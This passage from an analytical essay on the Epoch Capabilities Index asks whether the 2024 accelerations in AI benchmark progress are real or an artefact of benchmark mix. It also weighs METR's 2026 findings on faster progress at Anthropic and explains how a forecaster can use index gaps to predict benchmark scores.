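A smooth change of scale can turn a straight line into a curve, but it can't put a sharp corner in it, because it multiplies the speeds just before and just after any given moment by the same number. So if progress suddenly doubles in speed on the ECI, it also does on every smooth rescaling of the ECI.

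In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI reports a sharp change in trend of this kind in April 2024, when growth in the best ECI score became 90% faster. It found a similar but smaller acceleration, of 40%, in METR's time horizons in October 2024. Epoch considers the two results consistent and notes that both accelerations roughly coincide with the rise of reasoning models and reinforcement learning.

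The essay on y-axes offers another explanation, in which the index itself produces the corner. Many new benchmarks appeared in 2024, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models do well. Suppose that reasoning improves by 20 points a year and everything else by 5. An index that weights the two equally rises by 12.5 points a year. If new tests increase the weight of reasoning to 80%, the index rises by 17 points a year, even though the models are improving no faster than before.

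The essay finds some support for this in Epoch's data. Benchmarks from 2024 onwards separate models of similar ability about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. WeirdML, a single test that separates models less sharply, shows no acceleration. METR's measure also combines different sets of tests, one of very short software actions and one of longer tasks, and progress appears to speed up at about the point where models finish the short ones. The two accelerations may therefore both result from how people write tests, and should not count as independent evidence.

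The essay calls this case far from conclusive, which seems right. Steeper benchmarks should not by themselves make the ECI rise faster, since the formula gives each benchmark its own slope, which accounts for the difference. A real improvement in reasoning would also have led people to write harder reasoning tests, so we would expect the change in tests under either explanation. Running a fixed and varied set of tests on models from before and after 2024 would help distinguish the two explanations, but few old tests are still hard enough.

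#### The acceleration at Anthropic

A newer claim of acceleration rests on better data but has the same weaknesses. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal research and reported in November 2026. It used Anthropic's version of the ECI, which adds private benchmarks, and included unreleased models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Globaia puts the earlier rate at about 15 points a year and the later one at about 29.

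The size of the acceleration depends on which models we count. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the data from public models alone could be described as a single jump at Claude Mythos, with no change in speed before or after, but the unreleased models make that description harder to defend. When METR added other companies' models, the acceleration fell to 1.4 times. The paper suggests that this figure is closer to the truth if Anthropic was behind its competitors in 2025, because some of its faster progress was then catching up. It also suggests that 1.4 is too low if the competitors' earlier models were more closely tuned to the benchmarks.

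Epoch's public scores give some support to the first reading. In August 2025, GPT-5 had an ECI of 150 and Anthropic's best model, Opus 4.1, had 144.4. Scores for Anthropic's public models rose by about 13 points a year from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, then by 22 points a year up to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The record across all companies stayed on its trend of 14 points a year over the same months. However, Anthropic's 22-point rate is sensitive to the end date, and falls to 18 if we end with Opus 5 in July instead of Fable 5 in June.

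According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR stresses that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Overall, METR estimates that progress has roughly doubled in speed, but it would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful.

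Future progress depends on what caused the speedup, which can't be determined from the index. Globaia describes two explanations that fit the data equally well. If the speedup was a one-time increase, progress in 2027 will equal about two years at the old rate. If each gain in AI speeds up the research that produces the next one, a model by AI Futures Project forecasters gives the equivalent of four to five years. Extending a straight line on a chart of the ECI assumes the first explanation.

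### What a forecaster can infer from one index

When two models differ greatly in ECI, the one with the higher ECI will usually do better on a typical benchmark. The 90% intervals for the newest models extend about 3 points either way, so a gap of 1 or 2 points could easily be noise, but a gap of 10 is unlikely to be. Near the midpoint of a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, a 10-point gap corresponds to a difference of about 23 percentage points in benchmark score.

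The index also supports a rough forecast of its own future scores. If the record score kept rising by 14 points a year, it would go from 174 in November 2026 to 188 a year later. If all the leading companies improved at the 29 points a year that METR found at Anthropic, it would reach 203. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 190 and a slope of 0.1, a model at 188 would be expected to score 45%, and a model at 203 would be expected to score 79%. Both outcomes deserve some weight, as does a slowdown, because the trend of the past four years has had at least one break that no earlier score predicted.

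Forecasts are much less certain for tasks unlike those in the index, such as running a laboratory or managing a building site, because nobody knows how difficult these tasks are on Epoch's scale. The practical approach is to test several models of different strengths on a sample of the work. If models with higher ECIs do better, the index can help estimate how soon a later model will be good enough. If the models rank in a different order, the work depends on something the index doesn't capture, and the forecaster has to find out whether any developer is trying to improve models in that respect.
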